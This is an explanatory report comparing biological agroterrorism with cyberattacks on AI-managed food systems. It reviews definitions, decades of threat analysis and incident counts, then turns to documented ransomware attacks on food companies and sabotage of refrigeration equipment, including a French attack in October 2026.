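# Attacks on AI-managed food systems compared with biological agroterrorism

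## What are the two threats, and where does AI run food production?

Agroterrorism is deliberate harm to crops, livestock or the food supply, intended to cause fear, economic loss or instability. Governments have studied it for decades, mostly as a problem of disease, in which an attacker introduces an infection into a herd or field and the losses spread to trade and prices. A newer threat is that an attacker can lock the computers that farms, food factories and shops now depend on, change their settings or feed them false data. Some of these computers run artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning models trained on past data to determine how much to water, when to milk or what to order.

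*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a November 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), links the food sector's growing use of technology to greater vulnerability to cyberattack. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) named both threats together in its July 2025 farm security plan, which accused foreign countries of "malicious cyberoperations against food processors" and of developing potential tools for agroterrorism.

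### What counts as agroterrorism

The Extension Disaster Education Network, which links the outreach services of US universities, notes that agroterrorism has no standard definition. The definitions in use differ mainly in which weapons they include.

The Congressional Research Service's *Agroterrorism*, a 2007 briefing for the US Congress, defines the term narrowly as "the deliberate introduction of an animal or plant disease" with the goal of spreading fear, causing economic loss or undermining social stability. Killing animals or plants is only the means to those ends. The briefing focuses on biological weapons because analysts generally thought them a more potent threat to farming than chemical ones. A food security memo from the National Security Policy Center (2026) still defines the term in almost the same words.

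Other bodies define agroterrorism more broadly. Iowa State University's Center for Food Security and Public Health, quoted by the Extension Disaster Education Network, includes toxins, chemicals and radiological agents as well as living ones. A USDA handbook for investigators also treats chemical, biological and radiological agents together. *Agricultural Crop Security* (Mackelprang and Friedman, 2021) applies the term to any deliberate action to harm agriculture, by a state or anyone else, and adds nuclear threats to the list. Even so, it deals mostly with biological agents, which UF/IFAS Extension, the University of Florida's outreach service, considers the most probable weapon.

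Motive is the other point of difference. Vasconcelos Gioia, Lamielle and colleagues (2021), at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and INTERPOL, pair "agro-terrorism" with "agro-crime" in *Informing resilience building*. The second term can include someone who spreads disease for profit or out of a grudge, without aiming to frighten the public.

None of these definitions mentions software. Read literally, Mackelprang and Friedman's wording would cover a cyberattack on a dairy, but their list of weapons includes no cyberattacks. From here on, this report uses "agroterrorism" alone to mean attacks with biological agents, and names attacks through computers separately. Food defence, the protection of food against deliberate harm, covers both. Food safety deals with accidents, such as an undercooked batch.

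### The parts of a threat model

Security analysts compare dangers using a threat model, which describes a possible attack in terms of the actor, their capability and access, the weakness they would exploit, and the consequence.

The actors Mackelprang and Friedman discuss range from states with developed research programmes and non-state groups with substantial resources to a single neighbour, relative or employee who could do harm on a small scale. Their capability, meaning their skill, equipment and money, varies enormously.

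One difference between the two threats is access. To harm a herd with disease, someone or something has to physically reach the animals, and the Congressional Research Service observed that open fields and pastures are hard to secure. An attacker may be able to reach a computer from another continent, or through a business partner's system. Duncan, Reinhard and colleagues (2019) warned in *Cyberbiosecurity*, a paper on security where digital and biological systems meet, that an unsecured system at one small supplier could put everyone it trades with at risk.

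A weakness is anything that lets an attacker with access cause damage. Crowded livestock are a weakness because infection spreads quickly between animals, and so is the lack of a plan for computer failure on a farm. The consequences of an attack include the reactions of markets and the public as well as the direct losses. Even a rumour of certain diseases can halt a country's exports, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO warned that a cyberattack could lead to unsafe food and erode public trust.

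All five parts have to be present at once. A skilled group without access is no immediate danger to a given farm, and neither is an intruder who gets in but finds nothing important. A threat model describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is. Mackelprang and Friedman concede that attacks on agriculture appear to be rare and that accusations are hard to substantiate, but they add that the past is a poor guide to the future while the enabling technologies keep developing.

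### One decision, from sensor to machine

In an AI-managed food system, learned models make or shape operating decisions in food production or distribution. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the machinery of a "smart farm" as a network of sensors, processors, communication links and actuators (devices that turn a signal into movement).

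In AI-managed irrigation, for example, probes in the soil measure moisture, and a radio link carries the readings to a computer on the farm or in a distant data centre. There, a model trained on past seasons combines the readings with the weather forecast to estimate how much water the crop will need. Software turns the estimate into an instruction, such as watering the northern block for forty minutes tonight, and a controller opens the valves and starts the pump. The probes measure again the next morning, and the cycle repeats.

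The controller, valves and pump are operational technology, which means physical equipment, such as pumps, feeders and refrigerators, and the computers that control it. The model is part of the farm's information systems. An AI-managed system connects the two, so a calculation error can send water to the wrong place.

How easily that happens depends on a person's role in the decision. If the model only gives advice, it displays an estimate and the farmer decides whether to open the valve. Under supervised automation, the system schedules and runs the watering while someone watches and can stop it. Under full automation, nobody reviews individual decisions. One farm can use all three for different jobs. A photograph in *Farmers Are Embracing AI More Than Any Other Tech, McKinsey Says* (Hirtzer, 2026) shows data from seven autonomous robots on a California dairy farm, which uses an AI system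 to evaluate and milk its cows. That comes close to full automation of milking, but a person may still decide when to sell a calf.

### How widely farms use it

Surveys from 2026 put farmers' use of AI between 14% and 75%, in large part because their questions differed. According to RFD News' *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* (2026), the communications firm MorganMyers found that 75% of producers had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini to help run their farms. Almost half of that group did so at least once a week. Bushel (2026), a farm software company, surveyed more than 1,400 farmers in the United States and Canada and found that 14% currently used AI tools on their farms. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 5,500 farmers in ten countries between April and June, and Hirtzer reported that 17% used generative AI, which produces text or images on request, for farm-related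 tasks.

Most of this AI use seems to be for advice, and much of it has little to do with growing food. Bushel found that among larger farms that use AI, half use it for business or financial analysis and only a quarter for yield prediction or agronomy. If the same share applied to all AI users in the sample, about one farm in thirty would be using AI to help manage a crop.

Farmers also don't automatically follow the software's advice. Of the 400 US farmers surveyed for Purdue University's *High Input-Cost Concerns Continue to Weigh on Farmer Sentiment* (2026), 52% saw no meaningful benefit in AI or data-driven tools. The survey also found that 63% expected the recommendations to be sometimes difficult to follow, and another 22% expected them to be often difficult. Those answers could mean that the advice is hard to understand or that it is hard to carry out. In either case, a person has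 to act on a bad recommendation before it affects the field.

The broadest US count of machinery in fields and barns is USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025). It puts the share of farms using precision agriculture at 22% in 2025, down from 27% in 2023. The share was 50% in North Dakota, 42% in Iowa and Illinois, and 4% in West Virginia. These figures can include farms that use no AI, because USDA's question groups satellite guidance for tractors with soil mapping, drones, electronic tags, precision feeding and robotic milking, and a tractor can follow a satellite signal without a learned model on board. McKinsey found little use of robots on farms.

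USDA publishes the precision agriculture figure by state but not separately for greenhouses, and surveys of farmers do not cover processing plants or cold stores. Duncan and colleagues describe "smart" greenhouses that generate data worth protecting, and dairy processors that use computers to manage temperatures, ingredients and cleaning. These are examples of automation, some of which may be AI, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage of such facilities use AI.

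The share of farms using AI is also a poor measure of the share of food produced with it. Duncan and colleagues cite figures showing that small family farms make up 90% of US farms but account for 24% of the value of production. MorganMyers found that AI use was highest among dairy producers, younger farmers and larger operations. The share of the food supply that passes through AI-assisted businesses is therefore probably higher than the headline percentages, but there is still little evidence of machines acting on a model's output without anyone checking it.

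### Kinds of attack, and automation without AI

An *availability attack* stops a system from working. The most familiar form is ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of an attack that interrupts fertiliser mixing.

An *integrity attack* leaves a system running on false data or altered settings. Food & Drink Business reported that the security firm Claroty had found flaws in two widely used refrigeration controllers that would have let an intruder manipulate the cooling while the system kept reporting normal temperatures. The case never went beyond research, and both manufacturers have since released fixes.

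Two forms of integrity attack concern learned models in particular, and they differ in timing. *Data poisoning* corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that it later makes errors. If photographs of diseased leaves are labeled "healthy" during training, the finished model may miss that disease wherever farmers use it. A *falsified input* is false data given to a model that is already trained and in use. For example, if a soil probe's reading is falsified to show wet ground when the ground is dry, the irrigation model calculates that the crop needs no water. The model itself is not faulty, and it will give the right answer once the readings are accurate again. A poisoned model can keep making mistakes even with accurate readings, until someone finds the fault and retrains or replaces it.

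Duncan and colleagues also list threats to confidentiality, such as the exposure of private farm data. Stealing this data can seriously harm a business, but it does not by itself change how the pumps and feeders run.

Much food automation contains no AI. A timer that opens an irrigation valve at five every morning follows a rule that a person set, and so does a pasteuriser that holds milk at a fixed temperature. Kulkarni and colleagues note that many processors have automated their Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) systems, under which a plant identifies the steps where a control can prevent a hazard and then monitors them. A computer can monitor those steps using fixed limits, and a refrigeration controller can work the same way. Cooling Post's *World News* (2026) reported in November a second cyberattack on supermarket refrigerators and freezers across Europe, but that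 report alone is not evidence of an attack on AI.

An attack on a controller shows that intruders can reach equipment of a kind that a model might also command, but it takes separate evidence to show that anyone can corrupt the model. Smart farming also has the security problems of all the technologies it combines, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out. Ordinary ransomware can therefore halt an AI-managed farm without touching the model.

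### Cyberbiosecurity

Cyberbiosecurity studies security where digital and biological systems meet. It grew out of an attempt to join information technology and the life sciences, whose specialists tend to lack training in each other's subject. Randall Murch and colleagues set out the idea in 2018, and a year later Duncan and colleagues, including Murch, applied it to food and farming. They argued that established biosecurity deals with biological risks and does not protect against someone corrupting the computers that biological work relies on.

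Their paper covers dairy, meat animals, row crops, fruit and vegetables, and water. In pig breeding, for instance, a herd's future depends on pedigree records, and manipulating them could cause devastating losses for producers. Grain is very hard to trace back to a farm because buyers mix it at the first point of sale. Agroterrorism analysts would recognise this problem, since the Congressional Research Service had already said that mixing animals and grain helps disease spread. Duncan and colleagues proposed HACCP as a starting point for deciding where digital checks belong, though they acknowledged that a HACCP plan is specific to one facility and does not transfer easily to others.

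The field is still small. In *Assessing the Role of Cyberbiosecurity in Agriculture*, Drape, Magerkorth and colleagues analysed data from a two-day online workshop held in October 2020 with about 80 people from farming, food, universities, government and security. None of the participating groups had cybersecurity training and resources available, and the disciplines lacked a common vocabulary. The sample was small and self-selected, so the shortage may well be worse among ordinary farm businesses. *Agricultural Security Considerations for the U.S. Corn Belt* (Hoard, Williams and Luckey, 2026) still recommended more programmes to train agricultural professionals in biosecurity and cybersecurity.

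Four questions allow a direct comparison of agroterrorism with attacks on AI-managed food systems:

- What does each kind of attacker need?
- How long is the detection delay, the time between the start of an attack or outbreak and its recognition?
- How far does the damage spread through supply and prices? Much depends here on correlated failure, in which many sites fail together because they share a weakness, whether genetic, technical or commercial.
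- Which of the defences built up against agroterrorism also work against attacks on software and AI?

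## What did decades of agroterrorism analysis conclude, and has it held up?

Starting around 2000, a series of American studies concluded that farming was highly vulnerable to deliberate disease, and that an attack would be cheap to carry out and cause heavy losses. The evidence of vulnerability has held up fairly well, but terrorists have so far not exploited it as expected. Known biological attacks on farming have been rare and small. Analysts still disagree about whether this is because such attacks are hard, terrorists prefer other methods, or some attacks went unnoticed.

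### From state programmes to fears of terrorism

Several governments ran programmes in the twentieth century to develop biological weapons against crops or livestock. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and Mackelprang and Friedman describe the mid-century programmes as in decline by the 1970s, when the Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons. But Casagrande (2000), in *Biological Terrorism Targeted at Agriculture*, dates Soviet and Iraqi work to the 1980s. Those programmes have since ended too.

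Later writers drew different lessons from this history. Casagrande took it as a sign that weapons against farming are simpler to produce than weapons against people. Cameron and Pate, in *Planting Fear* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2001), stressed that even governments had needed dedicated facilities, staff and money. Both can be right, since a weapon against farming could be easier to produce than one against people and still be beyond most terrorists. According to Pandora Report's *Reaping What You Sow* (2020), scholars and policymakers largely agree that an attack on agriculture has lower costs and technical barriers than an attack with a human disease, but disagree about whether a terrorist group could manage one of any significant scale.

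Official warnings began before September 2001. In 1999 the Gilmore Commission, a federal panel on terrorism, told Congress that a biological attack on agriculture would be "virtually risk-free" for terrorists and very likely to succeed, according to a Congressional Research Service report that quotes it. Casagrande, then a doctoral student in biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar case in 2000. He wanted policymakers to treat an attack on farming as "high-consequence, high-probability", unlike mass-casualty bioterrorism, which they thought of as "high-consequence, low-probability". He considered the technical barriers low and expected a state sponsor to escape severe retaliation. Congress was less worried, and of the $15.9 million USDA requested for two counter-terrorism proposals in its 2001 budget, the House approved $2.9 million and the Senate $3.6 million.

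After the September 11 attacks, the study of agroterrorism gained funding and official standing. Parker (2002), in *Agricultural Bioterrorism*, called the United States "exceedingly vulnerable" and proposed a separate national strategy led by USDA. Parker was a USDA research manager on assignment at the National Defense University, so the proposal would have strengthened Parker's own department. Chalk (2004), in *Hitting America's Soft Underbelly*, a RAND study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, found similar weaknesses in US farming but cautioned that "vulnerability does not equate to risk".

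The government added agriculture to its list of critical infrastructure in December 2003. By the Congressional Research Service's count, yearly funding for farm-related homeland security rose from a baseline of $225 million to $818 million in 2007, which was still only 2.1% of the non-defence homeland security budget. When Tommy Thompson resigned as health secretary in December 2004, he said he could not understand why terrorists had not attacked the food supply, "because it is so easy to do".

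### The argument, step by step

Thompson's puzzle comes from an argument that most of these studies share. Farming is concentrated on large sites, its animals and crops are genetically alike, and its land is open to intruders. Foreign buyers stop trading after a single confirmed case of certain diseases. An attacker could therefore cause economic damage with a small outbreak.

The concentration of US farming is well documented. The Congressional Research Service calculated from the 2002 farm census that 6.7% of US farms accounted for 75% of the value of production, and Parker gave comparable figures for individual products. But that 6.7% was still 143,500 farms. Pate and Cameron (2001) argued in *Covert Biological Weapons Attacks Against Agricultural Targets* that the variety and geographic spread of US farming made a national catastrophe very unlikely, though regional economies could suffer.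 Some of the most striking figures were forecasts, such as Casagrande's in 2000 that 40 producers would supply 90% of the country's pigs by 2002 if trends continued.

Parker argued that limited genetic diversity may leave many farm species vulnerable to particular diseases, and that crowding lowers animals' resistance. The Irish potato famine of the nineteenth century is the classic example of a new disease striking a crop that had no protection against it. Cameron and Pate, who had interviewed a Cornell University plant pathologist, considered the famine an exception, because most crops have already been exposed to a variety of diseases and gained some resistance. They conceded that some farm populations lack this resistance because they have been isolated from foreign diseases.

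Causing an epidemic in an open field or pasture is much harder than getting into it. Cameron and Pate reported that drought in the eastern United States in 1999 prevented scores of university plant pathologists from creating disease epidemics in their own research plots. These experts had susceptible plants, legal access and as much time as they needed.

The claim about trade has the strongest support, because natural outbreaks have tested it repeatedly. In 1951 and 1952, Canada had a small outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of cattle, pigs and sheep. By Casagrande's figures, the outbreak infected 2,000 animals, and the export bans cost farmers about a thousand times as much as disinfection and carcass removal did.

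The evidence is weakest on motive. The Congressional Research Service cited agricultural documents and poison manuals from terrorist hideouts in Afghanistan, and Chalk cited al-Qaeda's declared intention to wage economic war on the United States. Both are signs of interest, but neither is a plan that someone tried to carry out. Chalk doubted that terrorists would make farming their main target, because the effects of disease are delayed and less dramatic than those of a bombing. He thought they might attack it as a secondary tactic, to add to the disorder from more conventional attacks, and the Congressional Research Service later largely agreed.

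Estimates of the total damage rest on scenarios as well. An earlier Congressional Research Service report, *Agroterrorism: Options in Congress*, cited expert estimates that a single attack with a highly contagious livestock disease would cost between $10 billion and $30 billion. It also noted that US intelligence agencies had not identified any terrorist act against American farm production. Casagrande opened with an invented news bulletin in which a fictional group claimed responsibility for diseased corn, and Mackelprang and Friedman illustrated the federal response with fictional vignettes. Scenarios help planners prepare, but like any threat model, they don't show how likely an attack is.

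Parker also called it a "plausible hypothesis" that someone had deliberately started Taiwan's 1997 foot-and-mouth epidemic, and mentioned suspicion of China without offering proof.

The well-supported parts of the argument therefore concern what happens once a disease is in a herd or field. They help much less in estimating how likely someone is to put it there, and Casagrande's "high-probability" label depended on that estimate.

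### What the incident counts include

Cameron and Pate published *Planting Fear* in September 2001, the year of Britain's huge natural epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease. They accepted that an outbreak could be devastating, but objected that many studies of deliberate attacks were "pure conjecture, based on worst-case scenarios". They used a database of actual incidents instead.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies at the Monterey Institute kept this database, which covered incidents in which individuals or non-state groups were involved with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Cameron and Pate found 21 incidents that might count as attacks on agriculture, only five of them in the United States. They judged that most were really product tampering, such as a 1978 case in which a Palestinian group used mercury against Israeli citrus fruit.

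Seth Carus of the National Defense University compiled a broader inventory of 222 cases of bioterrorism and biological crime in the twentieth century. Parker, whose research committee included Carus, reported that more than half of the cases, 121, were threats by people not known to possess any biological agent. In one of these, in 1984, an Australian prison inmate threatened to introduce foot-and-mouth disease. Only 24 cases involved confirmed use of an agent.

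| Source | Total | What the total includes | What remains under stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker, using Carus's inventory | 222 | Bioterrorism and biological crimes against any target, including threats, possession and hoaxes | 24 confirmed uses, of which 3 were against commercial animals or plants |
| Cameron and Pate, using the Monterey database | 21 | Possible attacks on agriculture by non-state actors, including chemical attacks and hoaxes | 7 with a biological element: 3 actual incidents, 3 hoaxes and 1 ambiguous event |
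| Chalk | 12 | Confirmed non-state use of biological agents against livestock or food since 1912 | 2 that Chalk considered terrorist in nature |

These counts are not independent, because Chalk drew on Carus and Parker. His list differs from Parker's mainly in leaving out actions by states, such as a Japanese military attempt in 1932 to poison an international commission investigating the takeover of Manchuria. Both lists include New Zealand farmers who spread a disease among wild rabbits in 1997. The farmers considered the rabbits pests and were not trying to frighten anyone.

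Chalk's two terrorist cases also fit the usual idea of agroterrorism poorly. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant food in Oregon to try to influence a county election, making 751 people ill. In 1952 the Mau Mau, an insurgent movement in Kenya, killed livestock with a plant toxin. Neither group introduced an animal or plant disease, so Chalk's list contains no act of agroterrorism under the Congressional Research Service's narrow definition.

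A loose summary can instead inflate the count. The US Justice Department's library describes the 21 incidents in Pate and Cameron as possible "biological" attacks, although Pate and Cameron wrote in the *Bulletin* that most involved chemicals. Anyone relying on the library's summary would triple the number of biological incidents.

The lists may also be missing attacks, since a deliberate outbreak can look just like a natural one. USDA officials suggested to Mackelprang and Friedman that training staff to recognise agroterrorism might be a low priority, because the vast majority of plant disease outbreaks are natural or accidental. Expecting those causes could lead the department to overlook an attack.

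False suspicions are also a problem. In 1989 a group called the Breeders allegedly released fruit flies in California to protest pesticide use. The authorities caught no one, and Cameron and Pate concluded that it was impossible to say whether the infestation was an attack. In 2020 people in all 50 US states began receiving packets of seeds they had not ordered, and USDA asked them not to plant any. Mackelprang and Friedman say the packets were probably part of a scam in which online sellers send out goods so they can write fake reviews.

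In a later book, published by the US Air Force in 2020, Carus and the military historian Reid Kirby found that almost all known terrorist attacks on agriculture with chemical or biological agents had been small and generally ineffective. Dodson (2023), in *Are the Threats of “Agroterrorism” Overblown?*, adds that they found no case in which such an attack disrupted an entire society. The closest example was a government operation, the US military's campaign against Vietnamese forces.

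### Is the threat overblown?

Dodson, a reporter writing for Ambrook Research, asked farmers and security specialists this question after two decades of federal spending. Seth Nitschke, a California rancher, had never heard the word "agroterrorism" in many years of farming and was more concerned about theft. He pointed out farms already take precautions against disease because natural outbreaks are so expensive. A beef rancher in Texas said farms had added surveillance because of hunting and theft. Ren McEachern, a former FBI agent who spent a few years on a terrorism task force in Florida, could not recall an agroterrorism case.

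The interviews are better evidence of how little official concern had reached farms than of the danger itself, because there were only half a dozen and ranchers do not see classified intelligence. Congress was not very concerned either. Senators introduced bills against agroterrorism in 2001 and 2005, and both died in committee. When Dodson asked about the 2005 bill, its sponsor's former legislative director had to contact old colleagues to find out what it was.

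Other people Dodson interviewed took the threat more seriously. Keith Tidball, an anthropologist at Cornell Cooperative Extension, believed the vulnerabilities were real and the technology to exploit them existed, but wanted farmers to be realistic about which dangers deserved their attention. Andrew Rose, a marketing consultant who gives talks to companies about these threats, estimated that for every public incident there were probably 19 or 20 that nobody heard about. Rose offered no data for that ratio, and counted cyberattacks, predatory scams and animal-rights activism as agroterrorism.

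Much of the disagreement comes from these definitions. Fraud and theft are common on farms, so agroterrorism is "endemic", as Rose called it, if the definition includes scams. If it includes only deliberate disease, there are almost no cases. Budgets and briefings that group these dangers together can make deliberate disease seem as well established as fraud and theft.

### The Michigan fungus case

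In June 2025 the FBI arrested Yunqing Jian, a Chinese plant scientist at the University of Michigan. Prosecutors accused her and her boyfriend, Zunyong Liu, of smuggling *Fusarium graminearum*, a fungus that causes head blight in wheat and other grains. Border officers had stopped Liu at Detroit's airport in 2024 with four samples. Federal investigators said the couple had tried before (Confino, 2025). Importing the fungus requires a government permit, which the university did not have.

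Jian was charged with conspiracy, smuggling, making false statements and visa fraud, but not terrorism. The Justice Department still cited scientific literature that classifies the fungus as a "potential agroterrorism weapon", and the Washington Examiner repeated the phrase in *Chinese scientist to be deported after pleading guilty in fungus smuggling case*.

Jian pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling and lying to investigators, and prosecutors dropped the conspiracy charge. Michigan Public's *Chinese scientist pleads guilty in US smuggling case* (2025) reports that she admitted asking a colleague in China to send her biological material, which US agents intercepted. Prosecutors wanted two years in prison, four times the maximum under the sentencing guidelines. Judge Susan DeClercq, who called the case "very strange", sentenced Jian to the five months she had already served. CBS News'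 *Chinese national who smuggled pathogens into Michigan has been deported, FBI says* reports that the FBI later confirmed her deportation. Liu is in China and unlikely to return.

Prosecutors and an expert for the defense described the danger very differently. *Chinese National Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced for Smuggling*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, quoted US Attorney Jerome Gorgon on "potentially catastrophic biomaterials". It attributed billions of dollars in annual losses worldwide to the fungus, and stressed Jian's Chinese government research funding and her loyalty to the Communist Party. Roger Innes, an Indiana University plant pathologist who reviewed the evidence for Jian's lawyers, saw "no risk to U.S. farmers, or anyone else" and no intent to create a more virulent strain. He thought Liu probably wanted to use a special microscope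 at the Michigan laboratory.

The fungus is already widespread in US fields, so the samples could have added little risk even if it is as destructive as the government described. Food Manufacturing's *What Is Fusarium Graminearum* also calls it a problem for farmers across the country. A few more samples of an established disease are a smaller threat than a new one. Innes was working for the defence, and an imported strain could in principle be worse than the local ones. However, the prosecutor in court, Michael Martin, warned of "devastating harm" without explaining how it would happen.

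Martin also told the judge that he had no evidence that Jian had "evil intent" or that she was working for the good of mankind. Jian wrote to the court that she had broken the rules under pressure to produce results and that her research was meant to protect crops.

The case is evidence that people can carry plant diseases across borders without permission, but not that anyone wants to use them against farms. In Carus's inventory, it would count at most as confirmed possession with no known attempt or threat, a category with five cases in the whole twentieth century. The USDA farm security plan, published a month after the arrests, included the accusation that foreign countries had "smuggled potential bioterrorism agents". If this referred to the Michigan samples, "potential" was an essential qualifier.

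### Predicting from a handful of events

So few agroterrorist attacks are on record that very different estimates of the risk can fit the same history. Suppose a country has kept good records for 50 years and found no attack. If the chance of an attack were 6% every year, the probability of that clean record would be about one in twenty (0.94 to the 50th power), which is unlikely but possible. A 6% yearly chance would also mean nearly even odds of at least one attack in the next decade. A yearly chance of one in ten thousand would fit the record better.

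The record is more useful for ruling out extreme claims. If the chance of an attack were one in four each year, the probability of 50 years without one would be less than one in a million. Each decade without an attack makes it harder to believe warnings that one is both easy and imminent.

Even this calculation holds only if the danger stays constant and no attack has gone undetected. Genetic engineering may lower some of the barriers, though Mackelprang and Friedman caution that turning an engineered organism into a weapon takes further expertise. Motives can also change, and Cameron and Pate worried that sensational reporting might give someone the idea of an attack. Kirby and Carus considered it impossible to predict whether past incidents are a guide to future ones.

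Analysts building a threat model can say much more about consequences, because natural outbreaks keep showing how diseases spread and how buyers react. This may be why the two camps recommended similar things. Chalk wanted more people trained to identify foreign animal diseases and a better system for farmers to report them. Cameron and Pate, who thought the threat exaggerated, called for disease surveillance down to the individual farm and more laboratory capacity. Hoard and colleagues recommended an emergency communication system for farmers and a fund for rapid research during a crisis. All of these measures would also be useful in a natural or accidental outbreak.

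The probability of an attack matters far more when a measure is useful only against deliberate harm. Mackelprang and Friedman, for example, wanted USDA to bring in forensic plant pathologists, who gather evidence for criminal investigations. Whether they are worth the money depends partly on how often such crimes will occur, which cannot be estimated reliably from the record. Parker answered that risks, "however small, are ignored at peril", but this doesn't help in deciding which small risks to spend money on first.

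## What attacks on digital food systems have happened?

Attacks on the computers that the food supply depends on are common, whereas known biological attacks on farming are rare. Most of the digital attacks involve ransomware, and the worst have stopped meat plants for days and left gaps on shop shelves for weeks. In October and November 2026, attackers instead took over refrigerators in hundreds of European shops and heated the food inside. France blames Iran for the October attack, although two pro-Russian groups have claimed responsibility. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning or deceiving an AI system in use on a farm.

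### Ransomware attacks on food companies

Ransomware gangs make money by shutting down businesses that can't wait long to resume work, and companies with perishable stock can wait less than most. The table covers five well-documented attacks, with figures mostly from the victims' own announcements.

| Victim | What stopped | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBS, meat processor, May 2021 | Beef plants in the United States and operations in Australia | All plants were running again within four days | $11 million ransom |
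| NEW Cooperative, grain and feed, September 2021 | The cooperative's computer systems, including software for managing soil | No clear public figure | No clear public figure; the gang demanded $5.9 million |
| Marks and Spencer (M&S), retailer, April 2025 | Online orders, and some of the systems that stock its food halls | More than six weeks for online orders | About £300 million in operating profit, before insurance and savings |
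| Co-op, grocer, April 2025 | Stock ordering and deliveries to shops | About two weeks before ordering began to recover | £206 million in sales and £80 million in profit in the first half of the year |
| United Natural Foods (UNFI), distributor, June 2025 | Ordering and deliveries to grocers | About three weeks for the main systems | $350 million to $400 million in sales |

JBS, the world's largest meat company, discovered an intrusion on a Sunday. By Tuesday its US beef plants, which handled about a fifth of the country's cattle, had closed. The FBI blamed REvil, a Russian-speaking gang. JBS had intact backups and said it lost less than one day's production. It still paid an $11 million ransom, when most of its plants were already running, to guard against further trouble and keep the attackers from leaking data. The ransom is therefore a poor measure of the damage. JBS had not obviously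 neglected its IT, since by its own account it employed more than 850 IT specialists and spent over $200 million a year on IT.

A ransomware attack by the BlackMatter gang forced NEW Cooperative, a farmer-owned cooperative in Iowa, to shut down its systems around the start of the 2021 harvest. In messages that later leaked, its negotiator told the gang that 40% of US grain production ran on the cooperative's software and that 11 million animals depended on it for their feeding schedules. The negotiator was trying to convince the gang that the cooperative was too important to attack, and no disruption on that scale followed. The cooperative found other ways to take in grain and send out feed. The FBI later counted ransomware attacks on six grain cooperatives during that autumn's harvest and warned that gangs might be timing attacks for seasons when farmers are least able to wait.

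The 2025 attacks cost far more, and they hit companies that move and sell food rather than produce it. M&S stopped taking online orders on 25 April and resumed on 10 June. Much of the £300 million cost was unrelated to food, because the website mainly sold clothing and home goods. In the food halls, staff went back to manual processes, which left gaps on the shelves and increased waste. M&S later recovered £100 million from its insurers.

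Co-op's shortages mattered more in places with few other shops, such as some Scottish islands. The attackers also stole the personal data of 6.5 million Co-op members. In July, British police arrested four people aged between 17 and 20 over the attacks on M&S, Co-op and the department store Harrods.

UNFI, the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods, noticed intruders on 5 June and took some of its systems offline to contain them. It reported "unauthorized activity" but did not confirm that it was ransomware. Co-op also cut off parts of its network, and the hackers later said this had stopped them from locking its data. Part of the disruption at each company therefore came from its own defensive shutdown, and the losses might have been greater without it.

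In these five attacks, the companies kept their buildings, lorries and stock but lost the information they needed to use them. None of the attacks depended on taking over a pump, a feeder or a refrigerator.

### What the incident counts miss

The Food and Ag-ISAC, a group through which food and farming companies share warnings about cyberattacks, counted 295 ransomware incidents in the sector in 2025, 29% more than in 2024. It counted 227 from January through July 2026, 62% more than in the same months of 2025.

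The second increase is less alarming than it looks. It implies about 140 incidents between January and July 2025, which leaves about 155 for the last five months of that year, or 31 a month. The 2026 figure averages 32 a month. On these numbers, the average rate jumped during 2025 and has barely changed since.

The true number of attacks could be much higher. Ransomware counts generally rely on the websites where gangs name victims who have not paid, so a company that pays quickly may never appear. Gangs can also exaggerate, or list a victim after stealing only a few files. Kulkarni and colleagues searched for publicly documented incidents and found only thirty between July 2011 and April 2023. Attacks have become more frequent since then, but much of the difference between thirty incidents in twelve years and 295 in one year must come from how each group counted.

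A count also gives a small packing firm the same weight as JBS and doesn't show whether any food was lost. It leaves out attacks in which nobody demands money, including sabotage such as the most destructive digital attack on food shops so far.

### Earlier sabotage of food equipment

Attackers had tampered with commercial refrigeration before 2026. In October 2025, a manufacturer warned its customers that hackers had targeted Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine and had hacked another 40 stores in Israel. The cybersecurity news site The Record described the warning in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026).

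More attempts followed after the Iran war began in February 2026. On 3 March, hackers who supported the Iranian government targeted the control systems of Jordan's national wheat silos, but Jordanian security teams stopped them before they did any damage. This account comes from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

The closest precedent was an attack on an Israeli food plant in May. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, refrigeration engineers went to the plant because its cold rooms were warming up. They expected a mechanical failure but found that someone had tampered with the controls and locked them out. They restored an older refrigeration system that night, but a newer one took days to repair. The attack destroyed three compressors, the machines that drive the cooling. The security firm Profero blamed Cyber Isnaad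 Front, an online persona it said the Iranian state directed.

### The French attack of October 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration equipment at about 700 French retail sites and made it heat food instead of cooling it. The main official account is CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a five-page report that France's Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre issued on 9 November. The centre brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the military's cyber command and the intelligence services.

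Most of the victims were supermarkets, including branches of Carrefour, Leclerc, Intermarché and Casino. The centre also knew of several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some cooperative food factories. In at least 15 cases the overheated equipment started a fire.

Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The report gives a total of 10,000 supermarkets in France, so the attack reached roughly 7% of them in one night. Staff threw away boxes of fresh and frozen food.

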